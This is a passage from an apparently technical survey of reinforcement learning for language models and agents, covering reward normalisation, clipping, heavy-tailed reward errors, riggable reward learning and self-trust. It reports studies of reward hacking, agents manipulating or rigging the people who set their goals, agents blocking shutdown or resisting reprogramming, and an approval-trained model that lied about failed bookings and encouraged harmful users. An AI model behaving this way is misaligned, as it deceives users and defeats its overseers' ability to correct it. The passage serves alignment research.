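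Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these quantities to p itself, though they add that a model able to solve every problem would reach the same best policy with any of them. Dr. GRPO, another variant, leaves out the division, so its objective is p. In a small simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled on them, so the distortion can also be useful.

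With graded rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation loses information. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Normalisation turns both into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the second group's differences may be mostly noise. In that paper's test, training without the division improved faster and reached higher rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, normalisation keeps only which attempt did better. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example in which this changes the direction of the average update as well as its size.

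*C-GRPO* (2026) instead divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch of tasks. This preserves the difference between large and small gaps within a batch, but a single advantage can be larger, because m in the √(m − 1) limit is now the size of the batch.

### Rare actions and old data

REINFORCE divides by the probability of each attempt, which is small when an action is rare. In a softmax network, this division mostly cancels because the probability of a rare action also changes slowly. The laboratory robot's score, for example, is 1 − p or −p, which never exceeds 1 in size.

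The danger returns when a trainer reuses old attempts. Generating attempts is expensive, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the batch comes from an older policy, and the trainer corrects for this by multiplying each action's contribution by an importance weight:

ρ = (new probability of the action) / (old probability of the action).

An action's weight is its new probability divided by its old one, so an action whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.05 has a weight of 50. The average weight under the old policy is always 1, since the old probabilities cancel and the new ones add up to 1. The product of the weights along an attempt is therefore a nonnegative martingale with no upper bound. By the maximal inequality, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, but its variance can be very large. Suppose the weights in a 1,000-token answer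 vary independently by about 10%. The average squared product is then 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, while a typical product is below 0.01, so a few answers would dominate the estimate.

Most current methods weight each token separately instead of using the full product, and they limit the weights by clipping. The usual rule comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017). For an action with advantage A, it uses the smaller of ρA and ρ′A, where ρ′ is ρ clipped to a fixed range. Zhao and colleagues use a range of 0.8 to 1.28.

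Suppose ρ is 50. If A is 2, the two products are 100 and 2.56. The rule takes 2.56, which no longer depends on the new policy, so the update stops making the action more likely. If A is −2, the products are −100 and −2.56, and the rule takes −100. Clipping therefore does not limit the signal from a failed action that has become much more likely. This lets training correct the mistake, but the correction can be very large. Zhao and colleagues describe μ-GRPO, which blocks some penalties when weights like ρ cross a threshold.

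A trainer can avoid importance weights by using each batch for only one update. *PearlVLA* (2026) does this for robots and *C-GRPO* does it for language models, but this requires generating new attempts for every update. Many trainers also cap the length of the whole gradient, as in the robot experiments. This limits the size of each step, but a term large enough to dominate the batch still determines the step's direction.

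### Rewards in log-odds

For many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, no program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring answer y to answer y′ is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Solving for the rewards gives r(y) − r(y′) = log(P/(1 − P)), the log-odds of the preference. The probability stays between 0 and 1, but the log-odds have no limit:

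| Probability of being preferred | Difference in reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 |

Raising the win probability from 99% to 99.9% increases the reward slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. As a result, a policy that wins less often can have a higher average reward. Suppose policy A's answers beat a reference answer with probability 80% on every prompt, while policy B's answers win with probability 99.99% on half of the prompts and 50% on the rest. B wins about 75% of the time on average, but its average reward is 4.6, compared with 1.4 for A.

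The log-odds of a martingale are not a martingale. If a 0.8 chance of success is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.7, its average stays at 0.8, but the average log-odds rise from 1.39 to 1.52. An agent rewarded in log-odds could raise its expected reward through such movements without becoming more likely to succeed.

### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model makes errors, and a policy that searches for high rewards tends to find them, so developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability/old probability) over the new policy's answers.

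Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high average rewards with almost no KL divergence from the original model, but are no more useful than it.

For example, suppose the original model's answers get a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy produces such answers with probability 10/t, which raises the average reward by about 10. The table compares the penalty for this change with the penalty for the same gain when the original probability is e^(−t), a light tail. The last column uses a different penalty, the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the average probability ratio.

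| Reward t | How often the new policy exploits the error | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail | Rényi cost, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain shrinks towards zero as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme. If every reward lay between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 could change the average reward by at most about 0.012. The limit has to apply to each reward. Kwa and colleagues show that capping only the average reward does not prevent the failure, because a rare exploit can still bring the average close to the cap with almost no KL divergence.

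The same researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models of the time. The rewards of 16,000 ordinary answers looked light-tailed, and those of random text were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. So the failure was a theoretical risk for those models, though the researchers thought later ones might have heavier tails.

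Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi penalty as a remedy. It grows quickly when a policy makes a very rare answer much more common, as the last column of the table shows. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in average reward when the reward's tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails, though not the 1/t³ tail in the example. They find that common open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they tested the penalty by making the rewards heavy-tailed or attacking the reward model. In both tests, the Rényi penalty restrained extreme rewards better than the KL penalty did and kept the learned reward more in line with a trusted one.

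### Putting a ceiling on learned rewards

A simpler remedy is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turns the log-odds back into a probability. Its method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the reward of a reference answer from that of the answer being scored, then applies the Bradley–Terry formula, so the result lies between 0 and 1. PAR would give the earlier policies A and B scores of 0.80 and 0.75, ranking them correctly.

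Researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO and several versions of the reward. Another language model then judged how often the new answers beat those from before reinforcement learning, after adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
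| Logarithm of the preference probability (a ceiling but no floor) | 47.6% |
| Average of five reward models (no fixed bound) | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

With the unchanged reward, the reward model's ratings kept rising while the answers got worse. Bounding the reward was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to limit this problem. Clipping bounds the reward at any given moment but did not help, probably because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises as the policy gets higher rewards. Averaging five reward models sets no ceiling but still worked fairly well, perhaps because their errors partly cancel.

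In further tests with four base models, three declined or collapsed when trained with unbounded rewards but stayed stable with PAR. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved steadily with either reward. Fu and colleagues report that PAR does little to improve the best result reached during training. Its main benefit is keeping performance high for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

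They think large rewards do harm mainly by making the critic's job harder. They prove that with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their γ of 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. But a single final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, which supports their idea.

PAR also helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Another reason may be that GRPO normalises rewards within each group, which limits any advantage to √(m − 1) in a group of m answers, however extreme the rewards. If one reward differs from the average by d, the other differences must add up to −d, so their squares add up to at least d²/(m − 1). Adding d² and dividing by m gives a variance of at least d²/(m − 1), so d divided by the standard deviation is at most √(m − 1). In a group of 16, an answer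 with a reward of a million therefore gets an advantage of at most 3.9, the same as a lone success on a pass-or-fail task.

That limits the damage from one update, but the faulty answer still gets the highest advantage in its group each time it appears, so training keeps making it more common. Bounding the rewards has the same weakness, because a program that accepts a wrong answer still gives it the maximum reward of 1. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that if a bad answer has a higher reward than the best one, maximising the reward can favour the bad answer, whatever the scale of the rewards.

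Giving a bad answer a middling reward can harm training. Suppose a model's answers earn an average reward of 0.2, a bad answer earns 0.6, and the best answer earns 1. Because the bad answer's reward is above average, training at first makes that answer more likely. The same paper proves that the model can then stall near the bad answer and improve only slowly, even though every reward is bounded and the best answer still has the highest one.

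## An agent that learns its goal from people it can influence

In the cases so far, the agent's goal was set before it began to act. People often can't say exactly what they want, so a designer may prefer to give the agent several candidate goals and let it learn the right one by asking people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. The people who answer such an agent's questions are part of the world it acts on, so it may get more reward by changing their answers than by following them.

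### Two advisers

Suppose an agent will adopt whichever of two goals an adviser names, and it may ask only one adviser. Adviser A would name goal 1 with probability 0.8, and adviser B would name it with probability 0.3. The agent can score 10 if it ends up with goal 1 but only 1 if it ends up with goal 2. Its expected scores are

asking A: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2;

asking B: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7.

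An agent that maximises its expected score asks A. Whether A or B has the better judgement doesn't enter the calculation.

The gain from asking A is the difference in probability times the difference in score, (0.8 − 0.3) × (10 − 1) = 4.5. The agent would give up almost 4.5 points to reach A, or to persuade B to answer as A does. If it could score 1,000 under goal 1, the gain would be 499.5. With no upper limit on scores, even a one-in-a-million increase in the probability that the answer is goal 1 can be worth giving up any fixed number of points.

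If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the gain can't exceed the difference in probability, which is 0.5 here. But the agent still prefers to ask A if goal 1 is easier. For example, if it can score 0.9 under goal 1 and 0.4 under goal 2, asking A gains it 0.25. A designer could also divide each goal's score by the best score the agent can achieve under that goal. Both goals would then be worth 1 and the gain would vanish, but only while the designer's estimates of those best scores stay correct. If an accident later halves what the agent can achieve under goal 2, the gain is 0.25 again.

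### When a learning process is riggable

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule that takes a complete history and assigns a probability to each candidate goal. (They call the candidates reward functions, but each one scores a complete history, so they are utility functions in the sense used so far.) The expected goal is the average of the candidates, weighted by these probabilities. With U₁ and U₂ as the two candidates, the expected goal is 0.8U₁ + 0.2U₂ if the agent asks A and 0.3U₁ + 0.7U₂ if it asks B.

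A process is unriggable if, from every history, the expected goal is the same under every policy. Otherwise it is riggable, as it is with the two advisers. An unriggable process gives every partial history an expected goal e(h_t), and

E[e(h_{t+1}) | h_t, a] = e(h_t) for every action a.

So the expected goal is a martingale whatever the agent does, whereas the value estimate M_t is a martingale only under the policy used to compute it. An agent that is bound to ask A can give goal 1 a probability of 0.8 from the start, and an agent that is bound to ask B can give it 0.3. Both forecasts are consistent and have no drift, but the agent can choose between them, which is the problem. The forum post *Reward function learning* splits the condition into two requirements, that the learning be Bayesian and that it not depend on the policy. An earlier post, *Cake or death*, called the condition "conservation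 of expected correctness".

Starting with a prior and updating it on evidence doesn't guarantee this. In an example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, someone has tossed a coin and left it on a rock. Suppose an agent's goal depends on which side is up when it last looks. The agent gives each side a probability of one half and updates when it sees the coin, but it can also turn the coin over.

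Rigging can also look like an ordinary request for information. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a hypothetical program that earns rewards for admitting forum users who know a password. If the program can send messages, it benefits from telling users the password when it asks them for it.

### Learning about a fact

The stronger condition is that the right goal depends only on facts the agent can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if each possible environment fixes the probabilities of the goals, and the agent learns about its goal only by learning which environment it is in. If no such description fits, the process is influenceable.

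Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's actions affect what evidence it sees but not which environment it started in, so its probabilities for the environments are martingales under every policy. The expected goal is a fixed weighted average of those probabilities, so it is a martingale too.

The converse is only partly true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that makes the same predictions and has the same expected goal after every complete history, though it may need a larger set of environments. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour.

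The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is unriggable because the child's choice of parent doesn't change the probability of either answer. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, that choice decides the career.

Ryan Carey, commenting on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), suggested a comparison with treatment effects. A drug that helps half of its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, even though it affects every patient. Likewise, an agent's choices have no average effect on its goal if the learning process is unriggable, and no effect in any individual case if the process is uninfluenceable.

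An unriggable process can also become riggable when the agent learns something new. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* supposes that the child finds one parent's diary. If the diary raises the probability that the mother will say "banker" to 0.9, while the father's stays at 0.5, the child can make that answer more likely by asking her. If the parents had agreed on an answer in advance, the diary would change both probabilities equally, and the child could not influence the answer by choosing whom to ask.

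### What the agents did

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid where a robot can ask a parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. The money earns 10 under the banker goal, the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor goal, and each step subtracts 0.1. The robot gives each goal a weight of one half until it asks, then adopts the first answer it hears. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this robot with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked.

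| What the parents would say | Process | What the ordinary robot learns to do | Its true score | Counterfactual robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | riggable | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | riggable | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | unriggable but influenceable | asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
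| Either answer, but always the same one | uninfluenceable | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the robot knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it, because only a spoken answer changes its goal. In the second row, it also knows the answer but avoids hearing it. While its goal is still half banker, it values the money at 5, minus the penalty for a step, but once a parent says "doctor", it can collect at most 1.

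The robot's detour in the first row loses 0.4 points under both goals compared with going straight to the money. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never does it. If one plan is certain to score higher than another under every candidate goal, it also scores higher under any average of those goals, and an unriggable process scores both plans by the same average. For every riggable process, one can replace the candidate goals, without changing the learning rule, so that the optimal agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

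An unriggable process removes the need for such detours. As *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* explains, if an agent already knows what a person would answer, it should already have the matching goal, so it gains nothing by asking or avoiding the question.

### Harm without rigging

In the third row of the table, the robot can't make either goal more likely, but it still asks the wrong parent. Armstrong and colleagues give a worse case. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black in a chess game, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black.

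With or without the swap, the probability that the agent's goal is for white to win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the agent can win 30% of its games when it tries to win and lose nearly all of them when it tries to lose, the swap raises its expected score from 0.3 to almost 1. The agent can do this because the martingale condition fixes only how often it learns each goal, and not the situations in which it learns them.

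An agent may also replace a slow source of information about its goal with a fast, random one. If its owner will choose between two equally likely goals next month, tossing a coin today leaves the expected goal unchanged and settles the goal a month sooner. The forum post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes the influence problem this way. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* gives a more harmful version, in which the agent builds a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other.

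An uninfluenceable learning process can still teach an agent the wrong goal. *Reward function learning the learning process* points out that "Learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is a goal that never changes. One reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* gave the example of an agent with the fixed goal of making its teacher smile. The agent has a strong reason to drug the teacher, even though it has no reason to influence which goal it learns. The reader concluded that a useful condition would have to treat the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment.

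### Treating answers as evidence

One fix is to assume there is a right goal, which the agent can't affect, and to treat people's answers as evidence about it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this direct learning in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

For the two advisers, suppose each goal is right with probability one half. Adviser A names goal 1 with probability 0.9 if it is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. For adviser B, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. Overall, A still names goal 1 with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3, but the agent now allows for each adviser's bias:

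| Answer | Probability of the answer | Probability that goal 1 is right |
|---|---|---|
| A names goal 1 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| A names goal 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| B names goal 1 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| B names goal 2 | 0.7 | 0.36 |

The last column averages 0.5 whichever adviser the agent asks, so the agent can't push the result towards goal 1. If it scores 1 for pursuing the right goal and 0 otherwise, it expects to score 0.60 after asking A and 0.70 after asking B. It therefore asks B, who is more informative.

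The scale of the goals still matters. With the original scores of 10 and 1, the agent would pursue goal 1 after any of the four answers, because even a 25% chance of 10 is worth more than a 75% chance of 1. Although the agent has no reason to rig the answer, it also has no reason to listen to it.

Direct learning also needs a model of how people's answers depend on the right goal. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent can't learn this model from data, because it never observes the right goal, so the designer has to supply it. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative or trust an answer it has corrupted. An agent might also interrogate people by force to get better evidence.

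A common model assumes that people pursue a fixed goal roughly rationally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even methods that allow for human mistakes usually assume that a person follows a fixed policy. The paper studies people who are still learning, whose behaviour such methods would misinterpret.

### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a fix that can be applied to any learning process. In their example, an agent is told to maximise whatever goal someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can rig this by writing the note itself. The fix is to define its goal as what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. Forging the note then gives the agent no information about its goal.

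In general, the designer picks a default policy, and the agent's goal is the one it would have learned by following that policy. If the default is to ask B, the probability of goal 1 is 0.3 whatever the agent does, and talking to A is useful only for learning what B would have said. This counterfactual process is always uninfluenceable.

Much depends on the choice of default policy. "Ask A" would be just as uninfluenceable and would give goal 1 a probability of 0.8, so someone still has to decide whose answer counts. The agent also has to predict what would have happened under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do so if the process that produces the answers is stable and works the same way in the real and imagined cases, though this may take a lot of computation. They also warn that the agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the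 default policy. For example, if the agent's own work reveals a danger and its owner responds by changing the goal, the agent may ignore the change because the owner would not have made it had the agent stayed idle.

### Cancelling the incentive

A third kind of repair leaves the influence in place and removes the benefit. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any riggable process unriggable by algebra. If the default is to ask B, the designer adds −0.5U₁ + 0.5U₂ to the agent's goal whenever it asks A:

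- If A names goal 1, the agent's goal becomes 0.5U₁ + 0.5U₂.
- If A names goal 2, the agent's goal becomes 1.5U₂ − 0.5U₁.

The average is 0.3U₁ + 0.7U₂, the same as for asking B. But in the second case the agent gains by doing badly at goal 1, which neither adviser asked for.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes ways to let an agent's reward depend on an event without giving it a motive to change the event's probability. For the two advisers, one could add 9 points to the agent's reward whenever it learns goal 2, so that both answers are worth 10. This requires estimating the 9 points accurately. An indifferent agent also has no reason to stop someone else from bribing the advisers.

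*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that can influence every source of feedback. In its method, a person judges an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes, so an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't systematically improve its own rating. The guarantee holds for a particular class of corruptions and relies on people being able to judge an action without waiting for its results.

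*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) applies a similar idea to changes in the agent's goal. The agent can refuse any change without penalty. The immediate reward for each action is the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took that action and refused the change, plus a small bonus if it accepts. In one test, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, but it can first detour to a button that blocks such requests. Under the new rewards the detour only wastes time, so the agent goes straight to its target and accepts a shutdown if one comes.

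Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, this doesn't reduce the agent's performance before someone sends a change. But the rewards discourage the agent from blocking changes only if blocking them leaves it at least slightly worse off. And because the rewards are calculated as if the agent refused every change, they give it no reason to seek out a correction it needs.

### When the answers change the person

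Experiments with language models suggest that the incentive to influence people matters in practice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on approval from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while treating the others normally.

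Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The model often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Other language models played the users, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, so the study doesn't show how common such users are.

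If an agent lies to a user about a booking, the user's real preference stays the same, and an uninfluenceable learning process could in principle recover it. The problem is harder when the agent changes what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a recommendation system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it has more than two steps.

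Using only Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system shows him conspiracies forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either leads to undesirable influence or is so cautious that the agent should do nothing in many settings.

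Bob's case weakens the repair that treats answers as evidence, because there may be no fixed fact about what he wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. So when a system satisfies the preferences people express, that alone doesn't show whether it is respecting those preferences or shaping them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that personalised assistants usually aim at a user's current preferences without allowing for changes in the user or society.

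Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to rule out rigging has to settle a great deal in advance. *Reward function learning the learning process* suggests measuring the rigging and tolerating a little of it in return for other benefits. For example, if the two advisers' probabilities differ by only 0.05 and all scores lie between 0 and 1, the agent gains at most 0.05 by choosing between them, and a penalty above 0.05 for doing so would outweigh the gain.

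## An agent that must rely on its own later estimates

An agent with a long task has to trust judgements it has not made yet. Its later self will read the evidence, revise the value estimate and choose the remaining actions. If the agent can already predict how its estimate will change, it should usually make that change now. But if it expects its later self to be wrong, it should keep its present estimate and try to stop that self from acting on the mistake.

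### The reflection principle

In 1983 the statistician Michael Goldstein argued that what someone now expects a quantity to be should equal the average of what they may later expect it to be. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger rule in 1984, which he called Reflection:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

The agent's current probability for A, on the supposition that it will later give A a probability of r, should be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives Goldstein's rule for probabilities.

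Both rules follow from the law of total expectation if the agent is sure to update by conditioning. There is also a betting argument, which doesn't assume any particular way of updating. Suppose an agent gives a 0.60 probability to a bridge opening on time, but expects its probability tomorrow, Q, to average 0.70. A bookmaker offers three trades, each at a price the agent considers fair at the time:

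1. Today, the agent sells the bookmaker a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the bridge opens on time.
2. Today, the agent pays $0.70 for a contract that will pay Q dollars tomorrow.
3. Tomorrow, the agent buys the ticket back for Q dollars.

The contract pays what the ticket costs to buy back, so the agent ends up with no ticket and $0.10 less, whatever happens to the bridge. If the agent expected its probability to fall, the bookmaker would reverse the trades. The same argument applies to a value estimate, which can be unbounded as long as the expectations are finite. Lin could not name a fair price for the St. Petersburg ticket because its expected value is infinite.

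An agent can satisfy Goldstein's rule without trusting its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and expects its later self to learn whether the statement is true, but then to give it probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The agent's expected later probability is 0.5, the same as its current one, so it satisfies the rule. But it violates Reflection, because conditional on its later probability being 1, it is now sure that the statement is false.

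A bookmaker can exploit this agent too. Today the agent will sell two tickets for a cent each because it thinks both are worthless. One is a ticket on the statement that is valid only if the agent's later probability is 1, and the other is a ticket against the statement that is valid only if that probability is 0. Tomorrow one of them will be valid, and the agent will pay 99 cents to buy it back, losing 97 cents overall in either case. So the martingale condition alone is not enough for an agent to trust its later self.

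### When the later self is wrong

A sure loss shows that the earlier and later estimates are inconsistent, but not which of them is faulty. Philosophers soon found cases where the later estimate is the faulty one.

William Talbott gives an example of memory loss. Someone who has just eaten spaghetti is certain of it, but in a year they will have forgotten and will give a probability of perhaps 0.1 to having eaten it that day, based on how often they eat spaghetti. It would be absurd for them to lower today's probability to 0.1. If the fact will matter in a year, they should write it down.

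David Christensen gives the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who has just swallowed it should still doubt that they can fly. Christensen also pointed out that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from a married couple who share a bank account and disagree about some event, even if both are rational. The drugged person's earlier and later selves are like the couple, so the betting argument gives the earlier self no reason to agree with the later one.

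An agent may only suspect a fault. Suppose it gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5, and a test will normally move that to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances. There is also a 10% chance that the equipment will fail and move it to 0.9 regardless of the truth. The later estimate will average 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the agent foresees an upward drift of 0.04, but it should keep its current estimate at 0.5. If the later self remembers the possible fault, however, a favourable result will move its estimate to only 0.83, and the average will be 0.5 again. An agent can therefore remove this kind of drift by ensuring that its later self knows what might have gone wrong.

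Reflection doesn't apply when an agent's values change, because it covers only estimates of the same thing. Suppose an agent manages a forest for its wildlife, and its owner will reprogram it next month to care about timber. Its expected utility will jump from 0.3 to 0.8, but these are estimates of different things, so the two selves may not disagree about anything, and the agent shouldn't report 0.8 now. It may well want to prevent the reprogramming, a difficulty Armstrong raised about agents whose values are due for an update.

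An agent should defer to its later self if it expects that self to remember what it knows now, learn only true things, draw sensible conclusions from them, and estimate the same quantity.

### Free information and upward drift

Drift can also come from a later self that is better than the agent assumes. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it well. If e is the evidence and a is the action, then

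E[max_a E[U | a, e]] ≥ max_a E[U | a].

The left-hand side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best action, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the action that looks best now will still be available after the agent sees e, so the best action at that point can't be worse.

Suppose the flight recorder lies in the northern trench with probability 0.6 or the southern one with probability 0.4, and the search robot has enough power to search only one. If it chooses now, it goes north and succeeds with probability 0.60. But a free sonar reading will name the right trench with probability 0.8:

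| Sonar reading | Probability of the reading | Best choice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | 0.56 | north | 0.857 |
| south | 0.44 | south | 0.727 |

The average chance of success is 0.80. A robot that plans for the reading estimates 0.80 from the start, and its estimate is a martingale. A robot that ignores its future learning starts at 0.60, and its estimate rises by 0.20 on average. This upward drift occurs because the robot does better than the policy it used for its calculations.

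If a human crew could take over at once with a 0.7 chance of success, this mistake would lead the second robot to hand over the job, although it would do better by taking the reading and searching. In general, an agent that ignores its future learning undervalues plans that postpone decisions.

Good's theorem, like Reflection, depends on the later self. If a fault will make the robot read "north" as "south" and "south" as "north", taking the reading lowers its chance of success to 0.20. A robot that foresees the fault should refuse the free reading or commit to the northern trench before it looks. The theorem also requires finite expectations and countably additive beliefs, but not bounded utility. Lin and the agent that could foresee a foregone conclusion had reason to pay to avoid free information because each failed to meet one of the two requirements.

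### Agents that need time to think

The law of total expectation assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so it would never be unsure about a distant digit of π. A real agent may give each possible digit a probability of 0.1, calculate for an hour and become certain, without observing anything new. Its probabilities for mathematical statements needn't come from one consistent prior, so nothing so far rules out drift in them.

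*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the consistent prior with a market. Each day, a program prices tickets on many mathematical statements. A ticket pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price, between $0 and $1, is the program's probability for that statement. A separate process slowly publishes proofs. Traders are reasonably fast programs that buy and sell tickets in amounts that vary continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The pricing program is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit the market, and the paper gives an algorithm for building one.

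A logical inductor obeys a version of Goldstein's rule that the paper calls "no expected net update":

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_{f(n)}(φ_n)].

Here P_n is the inductor's probability on day n, φ_n is the nth statement in a list that a fast program can write out, and f(n) is some later day. The sign ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. If the gap persisted, a trader could make the bookmaker's trades over and over. So an inductor that knows it will soon give a series of statements a high probability learns to give them a high probability now.

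The paper extends this result from probabilities to expected values of bounded quantities. On day n, the inductor calculates the expected value of a quantity X between 0 and 1 by dividing the range into n slices and averaging its probabilities that X exceeds 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. With four slices and probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected value is 0.6. Garrabrant and colleagues note that any other bounded range would work if the definitions keep track of the bounds. A quantity without an upper limit would need infinitely many slices, but the inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements on any day.

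The insane agent shows why one would want more than this. The paper also proves a self-trust theorem that resembles Reflection. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for a statement being above 0.95, a logical inductor now gives the statement a probability of at least about 0.95, even if it considers the statement unlikely without that condition.

The theorem has to be approximate because some statements are about the inductor itself. Take the statement "On day f(n), the inductor will give this statement a probability below 0.5." If the later probability is exactly 0.5, the statement is false. So, conditional on that later probability, the inductor should now give the statement a probability near 0, which contradicts van Fraassen's rule. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the contradiction by conditioning only on the later probability being extremely close to 0.5, in which case the inductor's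 current probability is roughly 0.5. In the exact case, the present self does better than the later self because the condition specifies the later self's exact estimate, and the statement is about that estimate. This exception to Reflection doesn't involve forgetting or bad judgement.

All these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor whose probabilities were all set to zero on day 23 would still meet the definition if it recovered afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that the known convergence bounds are poor and that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. A logical inductor only forms beliefs, so it needs a further rule to choose actions.

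### Promises and rewards

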